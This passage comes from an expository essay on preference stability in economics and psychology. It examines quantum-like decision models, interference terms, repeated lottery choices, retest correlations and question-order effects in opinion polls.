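She can still reverse a choice after choosing between the other two laptops. Suppose she is certain to rank b and c above a and d, and choosing between a and d is incompatible with choosing between b and c. She picks c from a, b and c. The shop then offers her all four, which is more than she can compare at once, so she compares a with d first and then compares the winner with b and c. The first comparison can unsettle her preference for c over b, so she may choose b, which she has just turned down. A completely stable shopper would choose c.

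Both papers describe a similar reversal, but in their version she first compares a with b. Under the compatibility rule, that comparison cannot undo her preference for c over b, so it would not produce the reversal.

Both papers interpret the model as a form of bounded rationality, or rational choice within limited mental capacity. The shopper chooses consistently among any three laptops but cannot rank all four at once. She deals with the larger menu in steps, as if she had a ranking of everything on it. More time or a pencil and paper would usually let a person with limited capacity find the best option, but they would not help this shopper, because she has no complete ranking to find and deciding one comparison can reopen another she had already made.

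The link with limited capacity is an assumption of the model, though. Someone who can compare only three laptops at a time might not know how the fourth compares with them. Limited attention doesn't imply that comparing a with d disturbs a settled preference between b and c.

### The interference term

Workers in dangerous industries often neglect safety equipment, even though they judged the risks sensibly before they took the job. To model this, Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, the employer imposes a dangerous task, and the workers choose only whether to use safety equipment. In the second, the workers first choose whether to keep their safe routine or take a new job that includes the dangerous task. Those who take the job then decide whether to use the equipment, while those who decline say whether they would use it if they had the job.

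Suppose the two choices are incompatible, and a worker's type is an arrow in a plane. Its coordinates along the "dangerous job" and "safe job" axes are λ₁ and λ₂, so she takes the dangerous job with probability λ₁². The arrow for "use the equipment" has coordinates μ₁ and μ₂ along the same axes. Once she has chosen the dangerous job, her own arrow lies on that axis, and she uses the equipment with probability μ₁². After choosing the safe job, the probability is μ₂². If she chooses a job first, the overall probability that she opts for the equipment is

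λ₁²μ₁² + λ₂²μ₂².

If the employer asks her about the equipment directly, it is

(λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂)² = λ₁²μ₁² + λ₂²μ₂² + 2λ₁λ₂μ₁μ₂.

The last part, 2λ₁λ₂μ₁μ₂, is the interference term. It is zero if she was already certain which job she would take, since λ₁ or λ₂ is then zero. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, so the theory does not predict in general whether an earlier choice makes a later one more or less likely.

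In the paper's invented example, every worker would use the equipment if asked directly, and a quarter would take the dangerous job. Each worker's arrow is then the same as the "use the equipment" arrow, so λ₁² and μ₁² are both 0.25, and λ₂² and μ₂² are both 0.75. If the workers choose a job first, the share who then choose to use the equipment is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5 per cent. The interference term accounts for the difference of 37.5 percentage points between this share and the 100 per cent who would use the equipment if asked directly.

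Selection cannot explain the 62.5 per cent, because that figure covers all the workers, including those who stayed in the safe job. Bold people may be more likely to take the dangerous job, which could explain a low figure among those who took it, but sorting people into two groups does not change the overall figure. If all the workers were willing to use the equipment, and choosing a job did not change them, it would still be 100 per cent.

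A real comparison would face another problem because the workers who decline the dangerous job answer a hypothetical question. People may answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, and that alone could create a gap.

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues suggest that the job choice draws on an abstract view of risk and the equipment choice on an emotional reaction to a concrete danger, and that the two are incompatible. They present their model as consistent with cognitive dissonance, the theory that people change their attitudes to justify what they have done. But in their example, a quarter of those who choose the safe job also say they would not use the equipment, which a need to justify choosing safety would not explain.

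### How much an interference term can show

Zwirn (2024), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, proposes an experiment with the same structure. One group answers a question that reveals whether its members are altruistic or selfish, then plays a Prisoner's Dilemma. A second, identical group plays without answering the question. If the question only reveals what people are like, the two groups should cooperate equally often. Zwirn accepts that a classical model can explain any difference by assuming that answering changed people's preferences, but finds this unsatisfactory, arguing that we are entitled to expect preferences to be fairly robust.

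That reply does not establish that preferences were indeterminate beforehand. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) prove that a model in which choices only reveal a fixed type cannot produce interference. They also prove that classical models in which choosing changes the type can reproduce essentially any data from sequences of decisions.

A classical version of the job example needs only three conditions for workers. Those who have not yet chosen a job always use the equipment. Choosing the dangerous job makes them bold, and they then use it with probability 0.25. Choosing the safe job makes them cautious, and they then use it with probability 0.75. This reproduces both the 100 per cent use before a job choice and the 62.5 per cent use after one, although every worker is in a definite condition throughout. An interference term is therefore evidence against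 complete stability, but any theory in which choosing changes the chooser might explain it.

Partial stability also restricts the size of the interference term. Let p₁ be the probability of choosing the dangerous job and then the equipment, and p₂ the probability of choosing the safe job and then the equipment. In the simple model above, the interference term must be either plus or minus 2√(p₁p₂). Many researchers allow the coordinates to be complex numbers, in which case the term can take any value between those two limits.

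Tull and Ozawa discuss an experiment in which people looked at pictures of faces and decided whether to attack or withdraw. When they decided directly, 69 per cent attacked. When they first classified the face as a good guy or a bad guy, 59 per cent attacked, made up of 7 per cent who had said "good" and 52 per cent who had said "bad". The limits here are plus and minus 0.38, so the observed difference of 0.10 is possible with complex coordinates but not with the real ones that Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues use. For a second set of faces, the difference did not fit the simple model even with complex coordinates.

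### A framing example with conflicting figures

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues also use interference to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is described differently. Their example is an experiment by the psychologist Dean Pruitt, published in 1970, in which two groups played the same Prisoner's Dilemma. One group saw a table of payoffs. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, but if only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The other group saw each player's decision as a choice between giving the other player 3 and taking 1 for oneself. Both descriptions lead to the same payoffs, but the second group cooperated much more.

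One explanation is that players think superficially and do not notice that the games are identical. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues propose instead that interpreting the game is itself a measurement, which changes the player before she decides. The preprint of their paper illustrates this with invented figures:

| Description | How the player sees the game | Probability of seeing it that way | Probability of then cooperating |
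|---|---|---|---|
| Table | A game for small stakes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Table | Like a real-life dilemma | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Separate decisions | A test of generosity | 0.4 | 1 |
| Separate decisions | A test of smartness | 0.6 | 0 |

These figures give a cooperation rate of 0.38 with the table and 0.40 with separate decisions. The interference terms are 0.37 and 0, respectively. If we add each term back to find how often players would cooperate without any framing, we get 0.75 for the table and 0.40 for separate decisions. Both groups are supposed to start with the same type, so these two probabilities should be equal. Making the first interference term negative gives 0.01, which doesn't match 0.40 either.

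The preprint also concludes that players cooperate more with the table, by about 0.36. Pruitt found the opposite, which the preprint's own figures also imply. The mistake comes from treating a larger interference term as more cooperation, when framing the game removes that term.

The idea can work with other figures. If 99 rather than 80 per cent of players see the table as a game for small stakes, they cooperate with probability 0.30. Both descriptions then imply that players would cooperate with probability 0.40 without framing. Zwirn's later account keeps the framing model but leaves out the numbers.

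The theory would be hard to test with framing even if the figures were consistent. An employer can ask about safety equipment without first offering a choice of jobs, but nobody can present a game without describing it. The unframed probability is therefore hypothetical, and an experimenter cannot measure either interference term directly.

### The same probability in both directions

The symmetry described earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Ultimatum Game also applies to the job example, because each answer corresponds to a single arrow. A worker who has just taken the dangerous job uses the equipment with probability 0.25, so a worker who has just decided to use the equipment must take the dangerous job with the same probability.

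Fixed preferences do not generally produce this symmetry. Suppose that 20 out of 100 workers would take the dangerous job, 80 would use the equipment, and 10 would do both. Half of those who would take the job would also use the equipment, but only an eighth of those who would use the equipment would also take the job. With fixed preferences, the two shares are equal only if as many people would take the job as would use the equipment, or if nobody would do both.

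Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, show that the restriction goes further for two questions with two answers each. Across both orders, there are eight probabilities of giving one answer after another. In the single-arrow model, any one of them determines the other seven. If 25 per cent of those who take the dangerous job use the equipment, 75 per cent of those who choose the safe job must use it. An observer can check this without reversing the order of the questions.

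Everyone who gives the same first answer ends up with the same arrow, so the prediction depends on the angle between the two questions and not on how people felt at the start. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that the angle can vary from person to person, since the equations still hold on average. But people who give a particular first answer may not be typical of the whole group, so this works only if the angle is unrelated to their first answer.

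Most of the survey data that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues examined fail the test. A defender of the theory can reply that the answers were coarse. Suppose one answer corresponds to a line and another to a plane at 45 degrees to it. Someone whose state is on the line gives the second answer with probability 0.5. Someone who has just given the second answer could have a state anywhere in the plane, including at right angles to the line, where the probability of giving the first answer is zero.

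The symmetry comes from the geometry of single arrows, and minimal disturbance alone does not require it. In Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky's more general theory, the two probabilities can differ, but if one is zero, so is the other. *The GTR-model* (2015) points out that more general probability models can also satisfy the symmetry, so finding it would not prove the single-arrow model.

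## Asking the same question again, at once and after months

Under both complete and partial stability, someone who faces the same choice twice in a row should answer the same way both times, so immediate repetition cannot distinguish the two assumptions. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky point out that both revealed preference theory and their own theory rely on choices being repeatable. Immediate repetition can therefore show whether a particular choice is suitable for testing the two assumptions.

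Suppose 60 per cent of shoppers choose the Toshiba over the Compaq, and the shop immediately asks them all again. Under either assumption, nobody switches. If each shopper instead gets a new random taste for every choice, favouring the Toshiba with probability 0.6, then 24 per cent (0.6 × 0.4) switch from the Toshiba to the Compaq and another 24 per cent switch the other way. Repeatability rules out stochastic preferences because they produce such reversals. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues note that random utility models, which let a person's tastes vary by chance, do not require repeatability.

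### The same question three times in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, had 80 students in Los Angeles choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, they told the students that each of seven questions would appear three times in a row. In one pair, the first lottery paid $0.50 or $4.50 with equal probability. The second paid $1.60, $2.25 or $2.80, with the middle amount twice as likely as either of the others. Only one randomly selected choice counted for payment, so the students could not build a portfolio by choosing different lotteries.

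Although 71 per cent of the students varied their answers to at least one of the seven questions, reversals were less common than that figure suggests. On each of the four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, between 33 and 48 per cent of students varied their answers. When three answers are not all the same, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so 22 to 32 per cent of pairs were reversals. Tossing a coin every time would produce reversals in 50 per cent of pairs. On each of the three questions with a clearly better option, at most 6 per cent of students varied their answers.

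On any one hard question, most students gave the same answer again. The easy questions are weak evidence for partial stability, because people had little hesitation to resolve. Repeatability is a demanding requirement only when people hesitate, and in those cases it often failed.

Higher stakes did not remove the reversals. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the payments by ten for 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, half of the students varied their answers to the lottery question described above. Students also varied their answers to questions that did not involve lotteries. Of 47 students choosing between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks, 34 per cent varied their answers. Another 57 students could take either $13 each for themselves and two other people, or $17 for themselves, $27 for one of the others and $1 for the third person.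 Of these students, 42 per cent varied their answers.

This experiment may not be a fair test of repeatability. Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky require repeatability only in elementary situations, because knowing that a choice will be repeated can change the decision. Someone who expects to answer three times can plan to take one lottery twice and the other once, so that her three answers carry out a single decision. The response times fit this explanation. On hard questions, the students took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the next two, about as long as it took to move the mouse. Of the students who had varied their answers, 79 per cent later said they did so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify.

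Repeating the question without warning would remove the opportunity to plan, though people could still remember their first answer and stick to it.

### Slips, passing tastes, mixing and drift

Reversals have several explanations that do not involve choosing changing the chooser. The simplest is that people have a fixed preference but sometimes slip. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues have developed this idea into what they call true-and-error models. In a basic version, a person gives the answer that contradicts her true preference with probability e. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

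2e(1 − e).

Switches from the Toshiba to the Compaq should be as common as the reverse, however many people truly prefer each laptop. A clear imbalance would suggest that preferences or errors had changed between the two answers.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (*Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, 2024) asked people to choose between pairs of gambles with outcomes from losing £1 to winning £5. Each pair appeared four times, with other pairs in between. The 155 people whose data they analysed gave the same answer in 80.7 per cent of comparisons between repeats. The same error rate of about 11 per cent on every choice would explain the other 19.3 per cent. Hey (*Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, 2001) had earlier repeated a larger set of gambles five times and found 89.8 per cent agreement between adjacent rounds, which would require an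 error rate of about 5 per cent.

Spicer and colleagues also tested whether people changed their answers because they had just seen different gambles. Half of the blocks repeated an earlier order exactly, but this made no difference to consistency. People did become more consistent after the first block, as a true-and-error model would predict if practice reduced slips. However, their choices came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility, and increasingly followed simple rules instead. People may therefore have become more consistent because they adopted a rule during the task, rather than because they expressed an existing preference more accurately.

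In a random utility model, the variation can be in the preference itself. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, describe the standard version, in which a person chooses x over y when

u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0.

Here u is the value she usually places on each option, and ε is a random term. Reversals are most likely when the two values are close. The random term may represent a mistake in comparing fixed values or a real but passing change in taste, caused by her mood for example. For one person choosing repeatedly from one pair, the two interpretations can give the same probabilities. Both are compatible with complete stability, as long as the choice itself does not cause the variation.

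Deliberate mixing is also compatible with complete stability. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a cautious person who values a lottery by several standards and judges it by the lowest result. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 to her by one standard and $4 by another, and the reverse holds for a second lottery. She then values each at $4. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, the combined gamble is worth between $4 and $10 by both standards, so she prefers the toss. Her answers can therefore differ while her preference stays the same.

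If tastes drift slowly, people should give the same answer when asked again at once and reverse their choices more often as the gap grows. Spicer and colleagues found that consistency fell with the distance between repeats, which a constant rate of slips cannot fully explain. In 2020, Birnbaum and Lucy Wan published a version of the true-and-error model with parameters that drift.

| Explanation | Same question again at once | As the gap grows |
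|---|---|---|
| Slips around a fixed preference | Some reversals | No increase |
| A new taste for every choice | Some reversals | No increase |
| A slowly drifting taste | Almost no reversals | More reversals |
| Deliberate mixing | Some reversals, especially if the person expects a repeat | No particular trend |
| Partial stability | No reversals | Reversals only after an incompatible choice or an outside change |

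These explanations can operate together, and researchers disagree about how much deliberate mixing contributes. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that mixing was the main cause of reversals in their data, partly because the distinction between hard and easy questions predicted reversals much better than the difference in expected utility between the two lotteries did. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a flaw in this argument. The hard questions all had very small differences in utility and the easy questions had large ones, with none in between, so the distinction between hard and easy absorbed the effect of the utility difference.

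Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 57 lottery pairs. They used 20 to estimate each person's utility function and the other 37, most of them with intermediate differences, to test it. Participants reversed their choices more often when the two lotteries' estimated values were closer. They could also choose to randomise explicitly, but the mixtures they chose did not match the proportions in their repeated choices.

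In a further experiment with 221 people, about 25 per cent paid for a coin toss at least once, and the other 165 never did. This is close to the 29 per cent of students who did so in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. Participants in the later experiment paid for a toss on only 4.5 per cent of the occasions when they could.

The new evidence on reversals comes from questions that were repeated with other questions in between. It weakens the case that people mix their answers deliberately in that setting, but it does not explain why they vary their answers when they know they will be asked the same question three times in a row. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney (2026) found that less than 15 per cent of observations in an experiment on mixing fitted a strict preference for mixtures. People who say they are hedging may therefore often be unsure which option they prefer.

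### From one snack choice to the next

If choosing changes values, earlier choices should help predict later ones. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in data from 30 people. Each person first stated how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs. Sixty pairs appeared twice. The closer together the two appearances were, the more likely people were to choose the same snack both times.

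To measure the changes, Zylberberg and colleagues started with the stated prices. After every choice, they added a fixed amount, δ, to the value of the chosen snack and subtracted it from the value of the rejected one. The best-fitting δ averaged 18 cents. The updated values predicted choices better than the stated prices did. They also predicted how long people took to decide, even though the procedure did not use response times. When the researchers applied the procedure to simulated choices based on fixed values, δ was close to zero.

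But the stated prices might have been inaccurate, and the choices might have revealed the true values. Zylberberg and colleagues addressed this by running the procedure backwards, from the last choice to the first. If the values were fixed, the direction should not matter, but the forward version fitted better. The same was true in a second dataset. In a third, where people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less, the direction made no significant difference.

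The forward version's better performance is good evidence that values were not fixed in the first two datasets, but it does not show that choosing changed them. The procedure starts from prices that people stated before making any choices. If tastes drift for any reason, those prices will describe the early choices better than the late ones, so the procedure will work better when run forwards.

Zylberberg and colleagues reproduced the main results with a model that has no separate change in value after the decision. In this model, a person judges a snack by gathering evidence about how much she wants it, and successive pieces of evidence resemble one another. When the snack appears again, the process continues from where it stopped. For example, seeing French fries may make someone notice that she wants something salty, which may influence her next few choices. The model produced a positive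 δ and the same advantage for the forward version.

They therefore think the change may happen during deliberation, but they cannot rule out that it happens afterwards. For complete stability, it matters more whether the change would have happened without the choice. If considering a pair of snacks alters how much the chooser values them, making a choice changes her, even if the final button press adds nothing. If she is getting hungrier, her preferences would have changed anyway. The order of her choices is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

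*From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* reports sequential effects in choices between sooner and later rewards too. In its model, memory traces of earlier choices cause these effects by making some patterns of choice more likely. Such traces could influence the next answer even if the person's underlying ranking stayed the same.

### What a retest correlation measures

Researchers usually study stability over months or years by giving people the same measure twice and correlating the scores. A high correlation indicates rank-order stability: people who scored high relative to others the first time tend to do so again. It does not show whether the average has changed. If four people score 2, 4, 6 and 8 on willingness to take risks and later score 3, 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is 1, although everyone has become more willing. If they instead score 8, 6, 4 and 2 the second time,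 the average is unchanged, but the correlation is −1.

If answering a question made everyone more cautious by the same amount, a retest correlation would not detect it. Comparing averages would, but it would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

Random error also lowers the correlation. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that does not come from such error. Suppose the scores on a questionnaire have a variance of 10, with 6 coming from real differences between people and 4 from random error. Its reliability is 0.6. If nobody changes and the errors in the two rounds are independent, the scores have only the real differences in common. Their covariance is 6, so their correlation is 6/10, or 0.6. More generally,

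observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability in round one × reliability in round two).

Two measures that each have a reliability of 0.6 correlate at only 0.6 even when the true correlation is 1. This reduction is called attenuation. If the observed correlation were 0.45, the estimated true correlation would be 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The correction needs a good estimate of reliability and assumes independent errors. People who remember and repeat an accidental answer make the measure look more reliable than it is.

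### Risk and time preferences over months and years

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, the largest recent analysis of risk preferences, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 358 measures from 579,114 people and calculated 74,264 retest correlations. In propensity measures, people report how willing they are to take risks. In frequency measures, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. Behavioural measures record their choices in tasks such as lotteries.

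Their model splits the reliable differences between people into a part that lasts and a part that can change. If R is the reliability, C is the share that can change, and S is the proportion of its correlation that survives each year, the expected retest correlation after t years is

R × [(1 − C) + C × Sᵗ].

With invented values of 0.6 for R, 0.5 for C and 0.8 for S, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and 0.33 after ten. With no time between the two measurements, it equals R, the reliability. The model can therefore separate random error, which lowers the correlation at every interval, from gradual change, which lowers it more as time passes.

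| Measure | Average reliability | Lowest and highest by subject | Average correlation with other measures of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethical risks) to 0.91 (smoking) | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) | 0.20 |

The behavioural measures come closest to the choices that Danilov and Lambert-Mogiliansky describe, but they are the least reliable. At a reliability of 0.25, results from two rounds would correlate at only about 0.25 even if nobody's preference had changed. Concluding from that correlation that most people had new risk preferences would mistake measurement error for change. There is also less evidence on these measures, which supplied only 1,674 of the retest correlations.

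The correlations for propensity and frequency measures fell substantially as the gap between measurements grew, which is a sign of real change. The correlations for propensity measures were highest in middle age. Bagaïni and colleagues found that both kinds of measure were somewhat less stable than major personality traits, but showed a similar pattern of some change and long-term stability.

An observer also has to use the same measure each time. Average correlations across the three kinds of measure were around 0.1 or lower. Reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well different measures agreed, so random error does not seem to be the main reason they disagree. Someone who calls herself a risk-taker in one survey and chooses safe lotteries in the next may not have changed.

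With time preferences, what counts as the same question can be unclear. Suppose someone chooses on 1 March between £10 that day and £11 a week later. On 29 March, an experimenter could again offer her £10 that day or £11 a week later. The wording is the same, but the payment dates are different. If she makes the same choice, it is time invariant. Alternatively, the experimenter could ask her on 1 March to choose between £10 on 29 March and £11 on 5 April, then offer the same two payments again on 29 March. If she makes the same choice, she is time consistent.

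On any one date, her choices are stationary if delaying both payments by the same amount does not change her answer. She violates stationarity if she chooses the £10 when it is available immediately but the £11 when both payments are delayed by a month. She can do this without any change in her attitude to waiting. In *Time Consistency*, Halevy (2015) designed experiments to separate stationarity from an unchanging attitude to waiting, and found that at least half of the participants were time consistent.

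*Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability for two choice tasks that measured both kinds of preference, and finds people's characteristics "remarkably stable over time". Choice tasks can therefore measure preferences reliably. The estimates correlated well with people's own reports of their financial decisions, but were largely unrelated to decisions in other areas.

### What a retest cannot attribute to the first question

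Even a fall in the true correlation would not show that the first question changed anyone. People age, change jobs and have new experiences between survey rounds, and everyone in the usual retest has answered the first question, so there is no comparison group. The model used by Bagaïni and colleagues does not solve this problem. If answering once shifted each person's preference by a random amount, and the shift lasted, the correlation between the two rounds would be lower at every interval, and this would appear in the model as unreliability.

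The missing comparison is a control group, randomly selected to skip the first round. If both groups answer in the second round and their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from having been asked before. The comparison has to use the second-round answers alone, because the control group has no earlier scores to correlate.

This comparison would detect a question that pushed people in a particular direction, but it could miss partial stability. A first choice changes the overall results of a second only if the two are incompatible. A repeatable choice is compatible with itself, so both groups would give the same results. To detect partial stability, the second round would have to ask a question that is incompatible with the first.

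## Reversing the order of two questions

Pollsters have long made a comparison that retest studies lack. In a split-ballot survey, a random half of the sample answers question A and then question B, while the other half answers B and then A. For each question, the half that answers it first is therefore a control group for the half that answers it second.

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Al Gore. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, analysed the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions. When the Clinton question came first, 53 per cent said yes, compared with 59 per cent when it came second. Gore's figure fell from 76 per cent when he came first to 67 per cent when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore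 23 percentage points in answers to the first question and 8 in answers to the second.

This is hard to reconcile with complete stability, although a split ballot cannot show whether answering the first question affected people or just hearing it did. To favour partial stability over other theories in which questions change people, we need a prediction about the pattern of the effect, and the projection rule gives us one.

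### Why matching answers should balance

Two answers match if both are yes or both are no. Under the projection rule, the total share of matching answers must be the same in both orders, even if the order changes how many people say yes to each question. Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question":

p(A yes, then B yes) + p(A no, then B no) = p(B yes, then A yes) + p(B no, then A no).

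The reason is easiest to see when each answer corresponds to a single arrow in a plane. The "yes" and "no" arrows for each question are at right angles, so if the two "yes" arrows are an angle θ apart, the two "no" arrows are too. Someone who says yes to A ends up on the "yes" arrow for A, and then says yes to B with probability cos²θ. Someone who says no to A then says no to B with the same probability. So the share of people who give matching answers is cos²θ, whatever they thought at the start. The angle is the same when B is asked first, so the share is too.

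Suppose θ is 30 degrees, which makes cos²θ equal to 0.75, and 90 per cent of people say yes to A when it comes first. Their arrow is then 18.4 degrees from the "yes" arrow for A. If it lies between the two "yes" arrows, it is 11.6 degrees from the one for B, and 96 per cent say yes to B when B comes first. When B comes second, the share is only

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Similarly, the share who say yes to A falls from 90 per cent when it comes first to 73 per cent when it comes second. The percentages for each pair of answers are:

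| Order | Yes to both | Yes, then no | No, then yes | No to both | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 67.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| B, then A | 72 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 75 |

Putting B first adds 4.5 points to "yes to both" and takes 4.5 points from "no to both".

The equality also holds when answers are coarse. Let P be the operation of projecting an arrow onto the subspace for "yes to A", and Q the same operation for B. Then 1 − P and 1 − Q project onto the subspaces for "no". When A comes first, the probability of matching answers depends on the starting arrow and on

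PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P).

The first term gives two yeses and the second gives two noes. Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so PP = P, and the expression simplifies to

1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q leaves this unchanged, so the order of the questions cannot affect the total. Tull and Ozawa confirm that every model of this kind satisfies the equality.

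The equality has no adjustable parameters, which is unusual for a prediction in psychology. But it does not predict which way opinions will move, or how far. Wang and Busemeyer explain the direction with an index of similarity between the two "yes" answers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the index is 0.84 for Clinton and Gore. They calculate it from the poll itself, so it describes the order effect but does not predict it.

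### The equality in opinion polls

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on four Gallup polls and two of their own laboratory experiments. The table shows how the percentage of yes answers to each question changed when that question came second, and the percentage of people who gave matching answers to the two questions in each order. For racial hostility, "yes" means the respondent said that many or almost all members of one race dislike the other.

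| Questions A and B | Change for A | Change for B | Matching, A first | Matching, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Clinton honest? Is Gore? | +5 | −9 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| Is Newt Gingrich honest? Is Bob Dole? | −7 | +3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Do white people dislike black people? Do black people dislike white people? | +12 | +10 | 82.1 | 80.2 |
| Should Pete Rose be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame? Should Joe Jackson? | −12 | −13 | 65.8 | 81.0 |
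| Racial hostility again (laboratory) | +23 | +15 | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| Affirmative action for minorities? For women? (laboratory) | +7 | −5 | 79.7 | 84.0 |

The first three polls fit the equality closely, even though they show three different patterns of order effect. The laboratory results are less informative because each experiment had only 224 usable participants. A gap of 8 points could easily be chance, but a real gap of that size could also have gone undetected.

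The baseball poll clearly violates the equality. Wang and Busemeyer note that before each question, interviewers told people why the player was ineligible. Rose was charged with gambling on baseball, and Jackson was charged with taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. The equality applies only if nothing except the first answer changes a person before the second question. Wang and Busemeyer therefore say that their model predicts the failure, though the results had been public since 2002.

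*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) challenges this explanation. If the background information counts as part of each question, the poll asked two longer questions back to back, and the equality should roughly hold. A defender could reply that learning about the charges changes a person before she answers, so the longer question does more than a minimally disturbing measurement would. That is reasonable for the baseball poll, but almost any question can remind people of something, so researchers need to decide in advance which questions are too informative to count, or they could explain away any failure of the equality.

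In 2014, Wang, Busemeyer, Tyler Solloway and Richard Shiffrin extended the test to 72 data sets, which did not include the baseball poll. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) reports that 70 were national surveys with 651 to 3,006 participants each. Of these, 66 came from the Pew Research Center and included every available survey from the previous decade in which Pew had reversed the order of two questions. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, by Costello and Watts, reproduces the main results. Across the 66 Pew surveys, order effects were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0004), but departures from the equality were not (p = 0.46). Across all 72 data sets, the changes in "yes to both" and "no to both" had a correlation of −0.82, so when one rose, the other usually fell.

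Many of these surveys could not have failed the test by much, because the departure from the equality can never exceed the size of the order effect. A survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically. Only 17 of the 72 data sets had an order effect above 10 percentage points by the measure Wang and her colleagues used. In those 17, departures stayed small even when the order effects were large, which is the best evidence for the equality. Many of the surveys also covered the same topics. In the list by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 26 of the Pew surveys paired approval of the president with satisfaction with the country, and another 15 paired approval of the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress.

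The equality seems to depend on asking the two questions back to back. The science news service Inside Science reports that, as Wang's team expected, the equality did not hold in a survey with a third question between them.

Later work has looked beyond yes-or-no polls. Costello and Watts describe a 2017 experiment by James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood in which people estimated candidates' chances of winning their party's nomination in the 2016 US presidential election, given their results in two primaries. The order of the primaries affected the estimates, but a version of the equality held on average. More recently, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* describes the equality as corroborated in attitude, perception and memory tasks. However, in *Question order effects*, Höhne and Goerres (2023) found no order effect when they asked 874 members of a German online panel two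 questions about political solidarity with Germany and Europe.

Most of this evidence concerns judgments, not preferences. Whether Gore is honest and whether many white people dislike black people are questions of fact. Approval of a president is closer to a preference, and support for affirmative action is closer still, because people say which policy they favour. But unlike shoppers, poll respondents don't receive what they choose. Applying the results to purchases requires assuming that order affects choices in the same way as it affects opinions.

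### A stricter test

The symmetry of the single-arrow model is a stricter requirement than the equality. It means that the probability of matching the first answer must be the same after a yes as after a no, and in both orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, these probabilities were very different:

- 92 per cent of those who first said yes to Clinton then said yes to Gore;
- 62 per cent of those who first said no to Clinton then said no to Gore;
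- 74 per cent of those who first said yes to Gore then said yes to Clinton;
- 89 per cent of those who first said no to Gore then said no to Clinton.

In each of the 72 data sets, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues made all six pairwise comparisons among these four probabilities. Even with a cautious correction for the number of tests, 65 data sets failed at least one comparison, and the median number of failures was four. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so fixed opinions could explain them. The single-arrow model therefore failed in every data set with a significant order effect.

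They also tested a single-arrow model of how people see ambiguous pictures, using groups of 52 and 64 students. The model failed one of the six comparisons, but this is weak evidence because the groups were so small.

The 30-degree example shows why the equality holds, but it cannot describe the voters in the Clinton–Gore poll. A model with coarse answers might still describe them, though Boyer-Kassem and colleagues warn against adding dimensions just to rescue the theory. If "yes, Clinton is honest" combines several more specific beliefs, researchers should try to identify those beliefs and ask about them directly. Answers to specific enough questions would correspond to single arrows and would have to pass the stricter test. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept that such questions may be hard to find.

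### Asking A, then B, then A again

The polls put each question to a person only once. If we repeat A after B in the 30-degree example, someone who first said yes to A says yes again with probability

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

The first product covers people who say yes to B in between, and the second covers those who say no. More than a third of people would contradict themselves after one intervening question.

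Khrennikov and colleagues find this implausible for questions like those about Clinton and Gore, though they accept that some questions can change an earlier answer. For example, someone who says she wants a chocolate bar may change her mind after answering whether she wants to lose weight. But it would be bizarre for her answer to change if the first question was whether she likes chocolate.

Coarse answers do not solve the problem. Suppose everyone, whatever their initial type, repeats their first answer to A after answering B. Then answering B must never move a person's arrow out of the subspace for their answer to A. For projections, this is possible only if the two questions are compatible, and compatible questions have no order effect.

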